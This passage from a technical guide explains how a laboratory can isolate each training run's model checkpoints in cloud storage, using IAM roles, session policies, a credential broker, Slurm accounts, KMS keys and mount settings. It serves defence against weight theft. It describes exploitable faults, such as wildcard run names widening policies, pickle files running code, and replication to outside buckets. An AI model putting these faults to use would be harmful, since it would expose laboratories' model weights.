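Deleting a namespace doesn't delete the checkpoints that its name gave access to. If someone later creates a new namespace called `r101` and associates it with the tag-filled role, its pods can read the old run's checkpoints. Of the six EKS tags, only the pod's UID permanently identifies a single Kubernetes object, and a policy can't use it to identify a run because every restart creates new pods. A stored session policy has a similar weakness because its association identifies the service account by name. The policy will probably apply to a new account with the old name unless someone deletes the association too.

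Google Cloud lets the administrator identify a service account by its UID, which Kubernetes generates when it creates the account. A new account with the same name has a different UID, so the old grant doesn't apply to it. UIDs also distinguish accounts that have the same name in different clusters. However, accidentally deleting a service account can interrupt a run, because recreating the account doesn't restore its access. The administrator has to issue new grants for r101 and its base model before the job can save again.

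### How many runs each design supports

The table compares the limits when each run has one identity and when it has four, one for each kind of job. The counts are for runs whose identities still exist, and other software in the same account or cluster reduces these counts.

| Design | Limit | Runs with one identity each | Runs with four identities each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AWS roles, default quota | 1,000 roles per account | 1,000 | 250 |
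| Separate AWS roles, maximum quota | 10,000 roles per account | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Any of the three designs with Pod Identity | 5,000 associations per cluster | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Separate Google Cloud service accounts, earlier default | 100 per project | 100 | 25 |
| Direct grants on Google Cloud | About 3,000 Kubernetes service accounts per cluster | 3,000 | 750 |

At the maximum role quota, a single EKS cluster runs out of associations before the account runs out of roles, so sharing a role doesn't increase the number of runs that one cluster can support. HackerNoon's comparison shows one shared role serving 10,000 customers, but giving each customer a namespace and an association would require at least two clusters.

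All the AWS designs have enough room for the example laboratory. Per-run roles are the safest because a job whose role is missing its policy has no access, whereas a job whose association is missing its session policy has access to everything. Tag-filled prefixes suit a laboratory with thousands of independent runs, since one policy covers them all. Stored session policies are most useful when the runs have irregular needs and the laboratory can't easily create more roles.

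### Slurm clusters

Many training clusters use Slurm, a scheduler that has no pods or Kubernetes service accounts. Slurm runs each job under the Linux account of the person who submitted it. If a researcher works on both r101 and r102, the jobs for both runs use the same Linux account, and either run can read credentials that the other leaves in the researcher's home directory. On rented cloud machines, jobs often use the machine's own role, which is shared by every job scheduled on that machine.

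In Slurm, the nearest equivalent to a run's service account is a Slurm account, a label normally used to track and limit computing time. An administrator can create one for each run, list the people who may use it, and configure Slurm to reject jobs that anyone else submits under that account. A job's name or comment isn't a safe substitute, because the submitter can write anything there.

Slurm can run an administrator's script, called a prolog, on each machine before a job starts. The script could read the job's account and obtain a session tagged `run=r101`. It must not use the machine's own role for this, because a job that can use that role could request a session for any other run. A separate service has to check the account and issue the credential. Pod Identity isn't available on a laboratory's self-hosted Kubernetes clusters either, so they also need signed tokens or such a service.

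### Who can start a job as r101

All of these designs protect a run only if no other jobs can start under its identity. Kubernetes doesn't guarantee this by default. Its *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create pods in a namespace implicitly gives access to many other resources there, since a pod can run as any service account in the namespace.

Suppose the laboratory keeps all its runs in one namespace, `training`, with service accounts from `r001` to `r200`. A researcher who is allowed to start jobs for r101 can write `serviceAccountName: r102` in the job's description and read r102's checkpoints. AWS would issue the credential correctly, and the logs would show an ordinary r102 job. If each run has its own namespace, the administrator can let the r101 team create pods only in `r101`.

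The four service accounts inside `r101` don't separate people from each other in the same way. Anyone who can start a training pod there can also start one as `clean` and delete old checkpoints. Separate accounts still limit what an attacker can do with a stolen training credential, or from inside a training job that has no permission to create pods. Some training software needs that permission to start its own workers. The laboratory can add an admission rule that rejects any pod whose creator isn't allowed to use its service account.

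Pods from different runs add a further risk when they share a machine. AWS warns that containers are not a security boundary, because pods on one machine share its operating system kernel. If a pod can also reach the machine's metadata service, it can obtain the machine's role and may be able to get other pods' credentials. Administrators can block that access for most pods, but not for those that use the machine's own network, as some training jobs do for speed. GKE makes a similar exception for such pods. Large training jobs usually fill whole machines, so the exposure is greatest for small evaluation and clean-up jobs. The scheduler should keep different runs' small jobs on separate machines when the checkpoints are valuable enough to justify the idle capacity.

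## The broker that issues credentials to jobs

A cloud provider can connect a job to a role, and with session tags to a prefix, but only through names that an administrator set up beforehand. This works for the job that trains r101, but it works poorly for an evaluation job that should read `step-5000` now and the next checkpoint ten minutes later. The provider also has no record that r101 started from r001, because that is a fact about the laboratory's research. Slurm doesn't connect jobs to roles or prefixes at all.

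A broker decides what a job may access when the job requests a credential. It must know which job is asking, which run it belongs to, and which other checkpoints that run may read. It then writes a policy for that job and obtains a credential limited by that policy. The evaluation job that compares 150 models can request access to one model at a time and never hold a credential for more than one. AWS points out that policies generated this way don't have to be stored in its permission system, so they don't count towards its limits on stored policies.

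### One request for r101

For a job that trains r101 on Kubernetes and AWS, a request could go like this:

1. Kubernetes puts a signed token in the job's pod. The token names the pod, the service account `train`, the namespace `r101` and the intended recipient, which is the broker. The job sends it to the broker over an encrypted connection.
2. The broker checks the token's signature, issuer, recipient and expiry time. It also asks Kubernetes whether the pod still exists, since a token copied from a finished pod could otherwise work until it expired.
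3. The broker looks up r101's record. The run is active, and its training jobs may read `runs/r001/final/` and read and write `runs/r101/`.
4. The broker fills these prefixes into a template, which produces the r101 session policy.
5. It calls AssumeRole on `training` with that policy and the session name `r101@job-7`.
6. It logs what it issued and returns the credential to the job with its expiry time.

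In pseudocode:

```
function issue(token):
    job = verify(token, issuer = CLUSTER, recipient = "checkpoint-broker")
    record = register.lookup(job.namespace)
    if record is missing or record.state != "active":
        refuse()

    grant = record.grants[job.service_account]       # "train"
    for name in grant.run_names:
        if not full_match("r[0-9]{3}", name):
            refuse()

    policy = fill_template(grant)
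    credential = assume_role("training", policy,
                             session_name = record.run + "@" + job.id,
                             seconds = 3600)
    log.append(job, policy, credential.key_id, credential.expiry)
    return credential
```

The job sends no run name, prefix or policy, so an attacker who controls the job has nothing to change in the request. If the log is unavailable, the function fails before it returns the credential. The log holds the key's ID, which is enough to match the credential to CloudTrail entries, but not the key's secret.

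On Google Cloud, the broker would build a Credential Access Boundary in step 4 and could then make the token locally. On Azure, it would sign a SAS. On a Slurm cluster, the prolog script could send the job ID to the broker, which would query Slurm's controller for the account the job runs under.

AWS has published this sequence under the name "token vending machine" for companies that store many customers' data together. In *Isolating SaaS Tenants with Dynamically Generated IAM Policies*, Tarr takes the customer's name from a verified token, fills in a template and assumes a role. In *Implement SaaS tenant isolation for Amazon S3*, Ward, Periyathambi and Davis apply the method to one prefix per customer and log each generated policy, but they say their version is not for production. Both examples run the vending code as a library inside the application, under a role that can assume the broad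 one. They therefore protect against mistakes, as Clever's design did, but not against an attacker inside the application, who could skip the library. A checkpoint broker has to run as a separate service, under an identity that no job can use.

### The run's record

The broker can only be as strict as the record it reads. For r101, the record might contain this:

```json
{
  "run": "r101",
  "state": "active",
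  "namespace": "r101",
  "grants": {
    "train": {
      "read": ["runs/r001/final/"],
      "read_write": ["runs/r101/"]
    },
    "clean": {
      "list": ["runs/r101/"],
      "delete": ["runs/r101/step-"]
    }
  },
  "approved_by": "owner-of-r001"
}
```

The entry for r001 is the most open to abuse because it gives access to another run's work. A laboratory could get it from several places.

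The job specification, the file a researcher submits to start a job, already names the base model. But the researcher can write any name there, so the broker should treat it as a request, not as permission. An experiment tracker, software that stores each run's settings and results, usually records which run started from which. But training code normally writes those records, so a compromised job could change its recorded parent from r001 to r102. An approval from r001's owner is the most reliable source but also the slowest. With 150 runs fine-tuned from r001, the owner would probably prefer to approve a team once and let its later runs inherit that approval.

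These sources work best together. The specification names the proposed base model, and the registration software checks it against the owner's approvals and stores the result in a database that jobs can't write to. If r101's job could add `runs/r102/` to its own record, the broker would include r102 at the next renewal, and the log would show a correctly issued credential.

An evaluation job needs its own entry, recording that it may read `runs/r101/step-5000/`. The scheduler that starts the job should write this entry and delete it when the job ends. If the job could choose the step itself, it could ask for every step of r101 in turn.

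### Run names that widen the policy

The template turns a name into a rule, so a name that contains a wildcard can produce an overly broad rule. AWS treats both the asterisk, as in `r1*`, and the question mark as wildcards. The question mark matches any single character, so `r10?` covers ten runs.

An empty name can be worse, depending on how the code joins the pieces. A name can be empty without any attack, for example when a field is missing from the record and the code substitutes a blank.

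| How the code builds the rule | Result for an empty name | What the credential covers |
|---|---|---|
| `"runs/" + name + "/*"` | `runs//*` | No checkpoints, because no key has two slashes there |
| Python's `os.path.join("runs", name, "*")` | `runs/*` | All 200 runs |
| Google Cloud's sample condition, with the name as its prefix | A test for names that begin with `objects/` and nothing more | The whole bucket |
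| The listing condition in Tarr's template | A blank prefix | The names of all objects in the bucket, but not their contents |

Tarr's listing condition also accepts the customer's name without a closing slash, so a job limited to `r101` could see the file names of `runs/r101-retry/` too.

The broker should accept a name only if the whole name matches a fixed pattern and is in the register. It should refuse any other name without trying to repair it, because a repair has to anticipate every special character in three policy languages. The registration software should apply the same check, so that a bad name fails while a researcher is there to correct it.

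### Data catalogs that issue storage credentials

Companies that analyse large datasets already run brokers of this kind. Each of their tables consists of many files in object storage, and a data catalog records where those files are and who may use them. When a query engine opens a table, the catalog checks the user's permissions and returns a temporary credential for that table's files. This is usually called credential vending.

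Apache Iceberg's *REST Catalog Protocol* defines a common way for engines to request these credentials. Apache Polaris, an open-source catalog, follows this protocol. Polaris's *Vended Credentials Reference* shows that the catalog uses the mechanisms a checkpoint broker would use: an inline session policy on AWS, a user delegation SAS on Azure and a Credential Access Boundary on Google Cloud.

| Catalog | What one credential covers | Access it can give |
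|---|---|---|
| Iceberg REST protocol | The storage prefixes of one table | Left to the catalog |
| Apache Polaris | The locations of one table | Read, list and write, as the caller's permissions allow |
| Unity Catalog, table | One table | Read, or read and write |
| Unity Catalog, path | One path in a registered external location | Read, read and write, or create a table |
| Unity Catalog, volume | One volume, a named collection of files | Read or write; read only if Databricks manages the volume's storage |

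Volumes are the closest match to checkpoints because they hold ordinary files, and Databricks gives images, PDFs and videos as examples. Databricks' *Unity Catalog credential vending for external system access* lists support for volumes as a public preview. A laboratory that already used Unity Catalog could register each run as an external volume. The job for r101 would then request one credential for its own volume and another for the base model's.

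Several details of these catalogs would suit a checkpoint broker. Callers of Databricks' *Generate Temporary Table Credential* identify the table by a UUID, which can't contain a wildcard. According to Databricks' *w.temporary_path_credentials*, a page on its Python library, neither ownership of a schema (a group of tables) nor the ALL PRIVILEGES grant includes the right to obtain storage credentials. A laboratory could likewise let a researcher see r001's test scores without letting their jobs copy its weights. Polaris can optionally add an unpredictable suffix to each new table's location. For checkpoints, this would keep an old grant on `runs/r101/` from applying to a later run with the same name.

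The table, as a unit of permission, carries over less well to runs and checkpoints. By default, Polaris refuses to register a table whose location overlaps another's. This prevents accidental sharing, but `runs/r101/step-5000/` lies inside `runs/r101/`, so a catalog with that rule couldn't register both a run and one of its checkpoints. None of these catalogs offers permission to list and delete without reading, which the clean-up job needs.

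The Iceberg protocol also allows remote signing, in which the client never gets a credential. The client sends each storage request to the catalog, which signs the request and returns it. A thief would have no credential to copy, and the catalog could cut off a client at once. But every checkpoint upload would need the broker, so a save would fail as soon as the broker went down.

### Published flaws in the scope

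Versions of Apache Polaris before 1.4.1 had the wildcard fault described above. They accepted asterisks in table names and copied them into the session policy (*CVE-2026-42810*). In tests, Polaris correctly refused an attacker direct access to `foo.t1`, a table on which the attacker had no permissions. The attacker then created a table called `*.*`, received a credential for it, and could use that credential to list, read, create and delete objects belonging to `foo.t1`. In the example laboratory, a researcher who could register a run called `*` would get the same result.

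According to Apache's 2026 advisories for Polaris, a quotation mark in a table name could break the boundary's condition on Google Cloud, as it could in Google's own samples. In a test on real Google Cloud storage, the credential for a table with such a name also worked on other tables and on unrelated files in the same bucket.

Other advisories on the list concern locations that the caller supplied. When a user began to create a table at a chosen location, Polaris issued a credential for that location before checking whether the user was allowed to use it. In some configurations, a user could change a table's metadata path without triggering the check, and Polaris would later issue credentials for the new path without checking it. A checkpoint broker avoids both faults if it takes every prefix from the record and checks it each time it issues a credential.

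The open-source version of Unity Catalog had a flaw in an earlier step, the proof of identity. OSV's *CVE-2026-27478* (2026) describes a service that took the issuer's name from the incoming token without checking that the issuer was trusted, so an attacker could impersonate any user. The pseudocode prevents this by passing a fixed `issuer` to `verify`. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, and OSV's *GHSA-qqcj-rghw-829x* lists 0.4.1 as the patched version.

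A test that only confirmed that r101's job could read r101 would miss all of these faults. The laboratory should also regularly test whether a credential for one run can be used to read, write, list or delete in another, and should include awkward names in the test.

### Renewal and outages

Credentials expire many times during a run of several weeks, so something on the job's side has to renew them. The storage library inside the training program can do this, or a small helper process on the same machine can. Google Cloud's samples use a refresh handler, a function that the library calls when a token is about to expire. In *Credential dispenser*, documentation from the video technology company castLabs, the worker renews its own credentials and gets separate ones for reading input and writing output. Separate credentials would also suit the job that publishes r101, which reads from one bucket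 and writes to another.

Jobs should be able to renew credentials through a separate request. In *REST*, Tudenhöfner proposed this for Iceberg because clients previously had to reload the whole table, which could use a lot of resources. The protocol now has an endpoint for renewal, but some software doesn't use it. Databricks warns, for example, that Iceberg 1.9.0 can't refresh credentials. A laboratory should therefore let a test job run past its first credential expiry before starting a month-long one.

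The broker should repeat every check at each renewal. If an administrator marks r101 as stopped, its jobs then lose access within an hour, when the last credential expires.

The earlier a job renews its credential, the longer a broker outage it can survive. A job that renews a one-hour credential with five minutes left may have only those five minutes if the broker fails at that moment. If it renews with 30 minutes left, it can continue for at least 30 minutes, and for up to an hour if it renewed just before the failure. Renewing every 30 minutes takes 1,440 requests over 30 days.

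A cache in the broker can interfere with this schedule. Apache Polaris' *Configuration Reference* lists a default credential lifetime of 3,600 seconds and a cache duration of 1,800 seconds. A client may therefore get a credential with only half its lifetime left, and a client that tries to renew before the halfway point may get the same credential back. The job should read the expiry time in each response rather than assume a full hour.

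If a broker outage outlasts the credential, r101's job keeps training but can't save. It should retry at random intervals, so that thousands of workers don't all call the broker at once when it recovers. Meanwhile, it should keep its latest checkpoint on local disks. A crash during the outage is worse, because the replacement job can't load anything. On 16,000 accelerators, a crash at the start of a two-hour outage would waste 32,000 accelerator-hours.

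Running several copies of the broker, each with its own copy of the register, makes such an outage less likely. Letting jobs fall back on the shared role would also keep them running, but an attacker inside r101's job could then block its connection to the broker and gain access to all 200 runs.

### The broker as a target

The main objection to a broker is that an attacker who takes it over can issue credentials for all 200 runs, whereas one who takes over r101's job gets access to two. In *Security Concern*, a discussion on the Polaris project's GitHub page, RB-ETArch adds that the service requesting a credential is not the program that uses it. S3 can't check whether the holder is the intended one, and CloudTrail logs the access under the catalog's role.

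RB-ETArch is right that anyone can use a copied credential. GitLab's *Trino*, an advisory on the query engine of that name, describes a leak in which users with write privileges could read issued credentials in the engine's query records. Having each job request its own credential from AWS would satisfy the rule that the requester should also be the user, but the job could then leave out the session policy. Jobs under a shared role already have access to everything, and the broker moves that access from hundreds of jobs running researchers' code to one service that runs none of that code.

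That service can be small, because a checkpoint broker only needs to verify a token, read a record, fill in a template and make one call to the cloud provider. Polaris does much more, and four of its six advisories from 2026 concern faults in that extra work. Two of the four involve locations chosen by the caller, and two involve the server reading or writing storage itself. In one of the latter, which Apache listed in September 2026, a user could redirect the server's storage requests to a host of the user's choice and capture the information that authenticated them. A broker that takes prefixes only from its record and never opens a checkpoint has no code in which these four faults could occur. The other two advisories concern names copied into policies, which any broker must guard against.

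Separate brokers limit what one break-in exposes. The laboratory could run one broker for r001 and the 150 models fine-tuned from it, and another for the 49 independent runs, preferably with their checkpoints in a different bucket. Each broker needs its own identity. Apache Polaris' *Configuring S3 Storage* describes a separate role for each catalog, but a single server may be able to assume all of them, and an attacker who controls that server can too. However, when a run needs checkpoints from both groups, its jobs must deal with two brokers.

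The people who operate the broker shouldn't be able to read checkpoints through it. Polaris' server identity needs permission only to assume the listed roles, and the trust policies on those roles can exclude the operators' personal accounts. But an operator who can change the broker's code can make it issue any credential, so each change should require a second person's approval. Changes to settings should require it too, because Polaris has a switch, meant only for tests, that turns off narrowing and gives every client the server's own credentials.

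Logs can reveal misuse of the broker only if the broker can't alter them. CloudTrail records every AssumeRole call independently of the broker, and the laboratory can send those records to an AWS account that the broker's operators don't control. A nightly comparison should match each call to an entry in the broker's own log and to a job that the scheduler was running at the time. A call that lacks either match suggests that someone has bypassed the broker or taken it over.

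Polaris can include the user's and table's names in the session name or in session tags, which partly solves the CloudTrail problem that RB-ETArch describes. But the names are only as trustworthy as the broker, because a compromised broker could label a stolen session `r101@job-7` while that job was running. If CloudTrail's logging of individual object reads is enabled, its records would still show a session named after r101 downloading r102's weights.

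## Permissions, keys and mounts over a checkpoint's life

A broker, a role or a standing grant can confine a job to one run, but someone still has to decide what the job may do there. Over a checkpoint's life, the jobs that write, test and delete it need different permissions.

### The actions at each stage

AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* gives the permission behind each request to S3. For r101, the stages need these:

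| Stage | S3 actions | What the job can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Write the shards | `s3:PutObject`, and `s3:AbortMultipartUpload` to cancel a failed upload | Reading, listing and deleting |
| Mark the checkpoint complete | `s3:PutObject` on a marker object | Reading, listing and deleting |
| Resume | `s3:GetObject`, and `s3:ListBucket` to find the latest step | Deleting |
| Evaluate | `s3:GetObject` on one checkpoint | Writing and deleting, and listing if an index names the files |
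| Delete old steps | `s3:ListBucket` and `s3:DeleteObject` | Reading and writing |
| Publish | `s3:GetObject` on `final/` and `s3:PutObject` in `lab-releases` | Deleting, and listing if an index names the files |

S3 has no separate permission for reading an object's metadata, so a request for its size and date needs `s3:GetObject`, which also allows downloading the object. A job that only checks whether every shard has arrived should list the prefix instead, since the listing includes sizes.

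Storage libraries upload large shards in parts. A job needs `s3:PutObject` to start the upload, send each part and complete it, but AWS lists a separate permission for cancelling, which r101's session policy lacks. CoreWeave, a cloud provider whose storage follows S3's interface, warns that the parts of an unfinished upload take up space, don't appear in normal listings and prevent anyone from deleting the bucket. A crashed job can't cancel its own uploads, so the administrator should also set a lifecycle rule, a standing instruction to the bucket, to cancel any upload still unfinished after a few days. AWS notes that legitimate uploads must then finish within that period. No job should have permission to change lifecycle rules, because a rule can also delete every object in the bucket.

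Whether a training job needs to delete anything often depends on how it marks a checkpoint complete. Some programs write to a temporary folder and rename it at the end. According to AWS's *S3 Files best practices*, a rename on S3 means writing each object again under a new key and deleting the original, so the job needs `s3:GetObject` and `s3:DeleteObject` as well as `s3:PutObject`. A program that writes a small marker object, such as `runs/r101/step-5000/COMPLETE`, after the last shard needs only `s3:PutObject`, as long as readers ignore any checkpoint without the marker.

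When a job publishes a checkpoint, S3 can copy the weights between buckets without sending them through the job, but only if a single credential allows both the read and the write. A job with a separate credential for each bucket has to download the weights and upload them again, which takes a few minutes for r101's 140 GB on a fast connection.

### Three bucket layouts

The example laboratory keeps all its runs in one bucket. It could instead give each team its own bucket, or move its most valuable models to a separate bucket or AWS account.

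| Layout | Limits that are easy to state | Limits that are hard to state |
|---|---|---|
| One bucket, one prefix per run | A job may read and write its own run | Different versioning or default encryption for each run |
| One bucket per team | A team may use all its own runs, with its own retention and default key | Separation within a team, and sharing between teams |
| Separate bucket or account for valuable models | Ordinary training jobs may not read these models at all | Exceptions for the many runs that start from them |

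Team buckets make policies shorter, because a rule can name the whole bucket. But r001 belongs to one team and many of its 150 fine-tuned models may belong to others, so the laboratory would still need prefix rules for r001. The prefix fault can also occur in bucket names. AWS warns that a pattern ending in `test*` also covers buckets called `test-bucket` and `testing`.

Storing r001 in a separate account gives the strongest limit, because a job in the training account can then read it only if both the job's role and the bucket policy allow it. An administrator who accidentally gives a training role access to every bucket therefore doesn't expose r001. The bucket policy should name individual roles. According to AWS, naming the whole training account delegates the permission to that account, so its administrators decide which roles can read r001.

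Moving r001 alone would leave the models fine-tuned from it, such as r101, exposed. Each fully fine-tuned model contains a complete set of weights with most of the base model's abilities, so a thief who can't reach r001 may find r101 nearly as useful. A laboratory that isolates a base model should treat the models built on it as equally or almost equally sensitive.

### Renaming and moving runs

Policies match text, so they don't update when a run is renamed. If the laboratory moves r001 to `runs/base-70b/`, the 150 fine-tuning runs still have permission to read `runs/r001/final/`, which is now empty, and their jobs fail at the next restart. The new prefix has no grants of its own, but a broader rule may already cover it. For example, moving r101 to `shared/r101/` would expose it to everyone who can read `shared/*`.

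The move is slow and requires broad access. If r101 has 20 full checkpoints, a job must copy nearly 20 TB, and it needs permission to read and delete under the old prefix and write under the new one.

It is better to store each run under a permanent identifier and keep its readable name in the register, where anyone can change it safely. If a move is unavoidable, the laboratory should copy the objects, create the new grants, update the register and wait for the old credentials to expire before deleting the old objects and grants.

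### Overwriting and deletion

Copying a model leaves the laboratory's own copy intact, but deleting or overwriting it may leave the laboratory without one. An attacker who can overwrite the model can also replace its weights with altered ones that the next job loads without an error. Older PyTorch checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads a file without restrictions. Write access to `runs/r001/final/`, unlike read access, could therefore let an attacker run code in all 150 fine-tuning jobs.

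Versioning is a bucket setting that keeps the old contents when a job overwrites or deletes an object. S3 Object Lock builds on it and prevents the deletion of particular versions until a set date.

| Request | No versioning | Versioning | Versioning and a lock on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write over an object | The old contents are gone | The old contents remain as an earlier version | Same as versioning |
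| Delete an object by name | The contents are gone | A marker hides the object, and the contents remain | Same as versioning |
| Delete a specific version | Does not apply | That version is gone | S3 refuses until the lock ends |

The last request needs a separate permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. A training job without it can't permanently destroy a checkpoint in a versioned bucket, even if it can overwrite every file. But a job that resumes will load the newest version, damaged or not, so someone still has to notice the problem. For r001, the register could record the version ID of each file in the final checkpoint, and fine-tuning jobs with `s3:GetObjectVersion` could request those versions.

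Versioning also means that an ordinary delete frees no space. The laboratory can give the clean-up job only `s3:DeleteObject` and let a lifecycle rule remove old versions after a week. If the job could delete versions itself, a faulty script could cause permanent loss. A week of deleted checkpoints takes up about 5.7 PB at the 820 TB a day that MLCommons's figures imply for a very large run. Anyone with `s3:GetObjectVersion` could still steal those checkpoints, and a policy that allows `s3:GetObject*` grants that permission.

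Object Lock has two modes, neither of which prevents theft. In governance mode, a principal with `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` can still delete a locked version, so no job should have that permission. In compliance mode, not even the account's owner can delete it until the retention date passes. Locks suit final checkpoints, which are few and which the laboratory expects to keep. Training jobs shouldn't set locks, since a compromised job could lock petabytes of useless data for years at the laboratory's expense.

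### Encryption keys as a second limit

S3 can encrypt each object with a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). S3 does the encryption and decryption itself, but it checks that the requester may use the key. A job then needs permission on both the object and its key:

| Request | Permission needed on the key |
|---|---|
| Upload in one piece | `kms:GenerateDataKey` |
| Upload in parts | `kms:GenerateDataKey` and `kms:Decrypt` |
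| Download | `kms:Decrypt` |
| Copy | `kms:Decrypt` on the source's key and `kms:GenerateDataKey` on the destination's |
| List or delete objects | None |

AWS explains that a multipart upload requires permission to decrypt because S3 has to read the encrypted parts before it can join them. A job that only writes large shards therefore needs `kms:Decrypt`, and only the lack of `s3:GetObject` stops it from reading. According to AWS re:Post's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3*, AWS's tools switch to multipart uploads automatically for large files, so a policy without `kms:Decrypt` could pass a test with a small file and then fail on the first real checkpoint.

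If all 200 runs share one key, permission to use it doesn't distinguish one run's jobs from another's. With a key for each run, a mistake in the S3 rules no longer exposes the weights by itself. If an administrator accidentally lets r102's role read all of `lab-checkpoints`, its jobs still can't decrypt r101. In an emergency, disabling r101's key soon stops everyone from reading r101 in that bucket, whatever credential they hold. This also stops r101's own job, and it doesn't prevent deletion.

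Separate keys help only if jobs differ in which keys they can use. Under the shared `training` role, each session policy has to name the run's keys, and a key's ARN is about 75 characters long. By the same calculation as before, an inline policy that fits 29 runs fits only about 11 if each run has its own key.

AWS has long charged $1 a month for each key a customer creates and $0.03 for every 10,000 requests, so 200 keys would cost about $200 a month. A run that saves 2.5 million files a day would add at least $7 a day in request charges. The administrative work probably costs more. Someone has to create each key, maintain its policy and make sure nobody deletes it while the laboratory still needs the run, because losing the key means losing every checkpoint it encrypts.

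Common settings can weaken the arrangement:

- A bucket has only one default key. In a shared bucket, each job must name its run's key at every upload, and a job that forgets will store its shards under the default. If an upload asks for KMS encryption but names no key, S3 uses a key that AWS manages for the whole account, according to AWS.
- S3's standard default encryption uses keys that S3 manages itself. It requires no key permission from the job, so the second check disappears.
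- S3 Bucket Keys reduce the number of KMS requests by reusing a temporary key for many objects. Without them, an administrator with one shared KMS key can still limit a job to decrypting objects under `runs/r101/`, because each KMS request includes the object's name. With them, the request includes only the bucket's name, so that condition can't distinguish runs. Separate keys for each run still work.

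On Google Cloud and Azure, the storage service uses the customer's key on behalf of every authorised caller. Giving each run its own key still lets the laboratory cut off access to that run's data in an emergency, but it doesn't add a second check on the job.

### Mounted buckets

Training code often reads checkpoints through a mount, which makes the bucket appear as a local directory such as `/checkpoints`. A separate program turns file operations into storage requests using its own credential. S3 checks that credential, so the job's narrow credential doesn't limit what the job can read through the mount.

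Mountpoint for Amazon S3 is AWS's program for this. On an ordinary machine it uses the credentials in effect when someone mounts the bucket, which may come from the machine's role. On Kubernetes, a driver manages the mounts, and AWS's *Configuring the Mountpoint for Amazon S3 CSI Driver* describes two settings:

| Setting for `authenticationSource` | Credential used |
|---|---|
| `driver` (the default) | The driver's own, which is the same for the whole cluster. If the driver has none, it uses the machine's role. |
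| `pod` | The one belonging to the pod's service account |

Suppose r101's pods run under `run-r101`, which can reach only r101 and its base model, but mount `lab-checkpoints` with the default setting. If the driver's role can read the whole bucket, the pods can open `/checkpoints/runs/r102/` like any other folder, and the storage logs will show the driver's role. The administrator has to change the setting in each volume's definition:

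```yaml
csi:
  driver: s3.csi.aws.com
  volumeHandle: r101-checkpoints
  volumeAttributes:
    bucketName: lab-checkpoints
    authenticationSource: pod
```

With `pod`, the driver ignores its own credential. It accepts only EKS Pod Identity or an older AWS method that also uses service accounts, so it can't use a credential from the laboratory's own broker. A session policy stored with the Pod Identity association should still apply, because EKS adds it when assuming the role.

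A mount can also show only one prefix. If the mount uses the driver's credential, this confines a pod that can't change the volume's definition, but a researcher with permission to create volumes could mount the whole bucket.

Setup guides can leave a laboratory with one shared credential. Exoscale, a European cloud provider, shows how to install the Mountpoint driver with a single API key that the driver reads at startup. Nebius, a cloud provider for AI companies, suggests putting the mount's service account in a default group of viewers or editors. Both methods are quick to set up, but they don't keep one training run's access separate from another's.

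Cloud Storage FUSE, Google's equivalent, uses the pod's Kubernetes service account on GKE, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the Cloud Storage FUSE CSI driver for GKE*. That is a safer default, but the guide's commands grant access to a whole bucket or to every bucket in the project. The laboratory would have to grant access to managed folders instead and test that the mount still works. Pods that use the machine's own network need GKE version 1.33.3-gke.1226000 or later and the `hostNetworkPodKSA` setting.

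### File systems synchronised with a bucket

Some laboratories put a faster shared file system between the cluster and the bucket. Lustre, a parallel file system common on large clusters, can import files from a bucket and export changes back to it. AWS's S3 Files, generally available since April 2026, presents a bucket as a file system and keeps the two synchronised.

S3 Files needs one role for synchronisation and another for the machines that mount the file system. The policy in AWS's *Prerequisites for S3 Files* lets the synchronisation role read, write and delete throughout the bucket, including old versions, and use the keys that encrypt its objects. The example policy for the machines' role also grants read access to the whole bucket, for speed, although AWS says the administrator can restrict this to a prefix.

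A job that reads through the file system faces different checks from one that calls S3. AWS's *How S3 Files works with IAM* says that AWS checks the role's permissions at the mount and then applies POSIX permissions, the Unix rules on which user may open which file. Checkpoints that a job wrote through S3 have no POSIX permissions attached, and AWS's *POSIX permissions in S3 Files* says that the default lets every user read them. If r101 saves through S3 with a narrow credential and r102's machine mounts the file system, r102 may be able to read r101's weights. Stricter POSIX permissions don't affect anyone who can read the objects directly through S3.

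The simplest remedy is to create each file system over a single run's prefix. Several runs can also share a file system through access points, each of which confines its users to one directory. But AWS's *Control client access to an S3 Files file system* warns that any role with permission to mount can use any access point unless a policy on the file system forbids it. AWS recommends two statements for each role, one that allows its access point and one that denies the others. A file system's policy is limited to 20,000 characters, enough for about 30 such pairs, so 200 runs would need about seven file systems.

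Storage products that offer the same files over several protocols have a similar problem. VAST Data's *Controlling File and Directory Permissions Across Protocols* explains that file protocols and S3 each traditionally use their own permission system. A job that is refused a file over S3 may still be able to open it over NFS, the usual protocol for network file systems, so a laboratory with such a product has to test every protocol that a job can use.

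### Caches and replicas

A cache keeps recently read files close to the GPUs, and S3's permission check may no longer apply to files read from it. Version 2 of the Mountpoint driver lets pods on the same machine share a mount and its cache if their settings match. AWS's *Mountpoint for Amazon S3 CSI driver v2* lists the namespace and service account name among those settings. Runs with their own namespaces don't share a cache, but runs with the same namespace and service account can.

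Separate caching systems need the same scrutiny. In Alluxio, which caches data between a cluster and its storage, any S3 mount without its own credential uses a global one, and the recommended credential on EKS is the machine's role. The cache can then fetch data from any run, so its own access rules have to control which runs each job can use.

Replication copies new objects to a second bucket, usually so that the data survives the loss of the first. The second bucket has its own policy, and S3 may encrypt the copies with a different key. A deny on `runs/r101/` in the first bucket's policy doesn't apply to the copies. Deleting a specific version from the first bucket also leaves its replica in place. Permission to configure replication is dangerous because someone who can also assign a suitable role could have S3 send every new checkpoint to a bucket in their own account.

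The laboratory should check for these other copies of each checkpoint:

| Copy | Who may be able to read it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Older versions in the same bucket | Anyone with `s3:GetObjectVersion` | Set a lifecycle rule to remove them |
| Replicas and backups | Anyone the other bucket's policy admits | Apply the same limits for each run, and the same deletion dates |
| Files in a synchronised file system, including its lost-and-found directory | Anyone who can mount it | Limit the file system to one prefix and remove unused files after a few days |
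| Caches and local disks on training machines | Later jobs, or other jobs on the same machine | Erase them before another run uses the machine |
| Copies on an evaluation cluster | Any job with access to that cluster's storage | Delete them after the test |
| Merged, compressed or converted weights | Anyone with access to the place where the job saved them | Register them and give them their own grants |
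| Models fine-tuned from the checkpoint | Anyone who can read those runs | Protect them about as strictly as the base model |
| Weights in `lab-releases` and on serving machines | The publishing and serving jobs, and the machines' administrators | Use separate roles from those for training |
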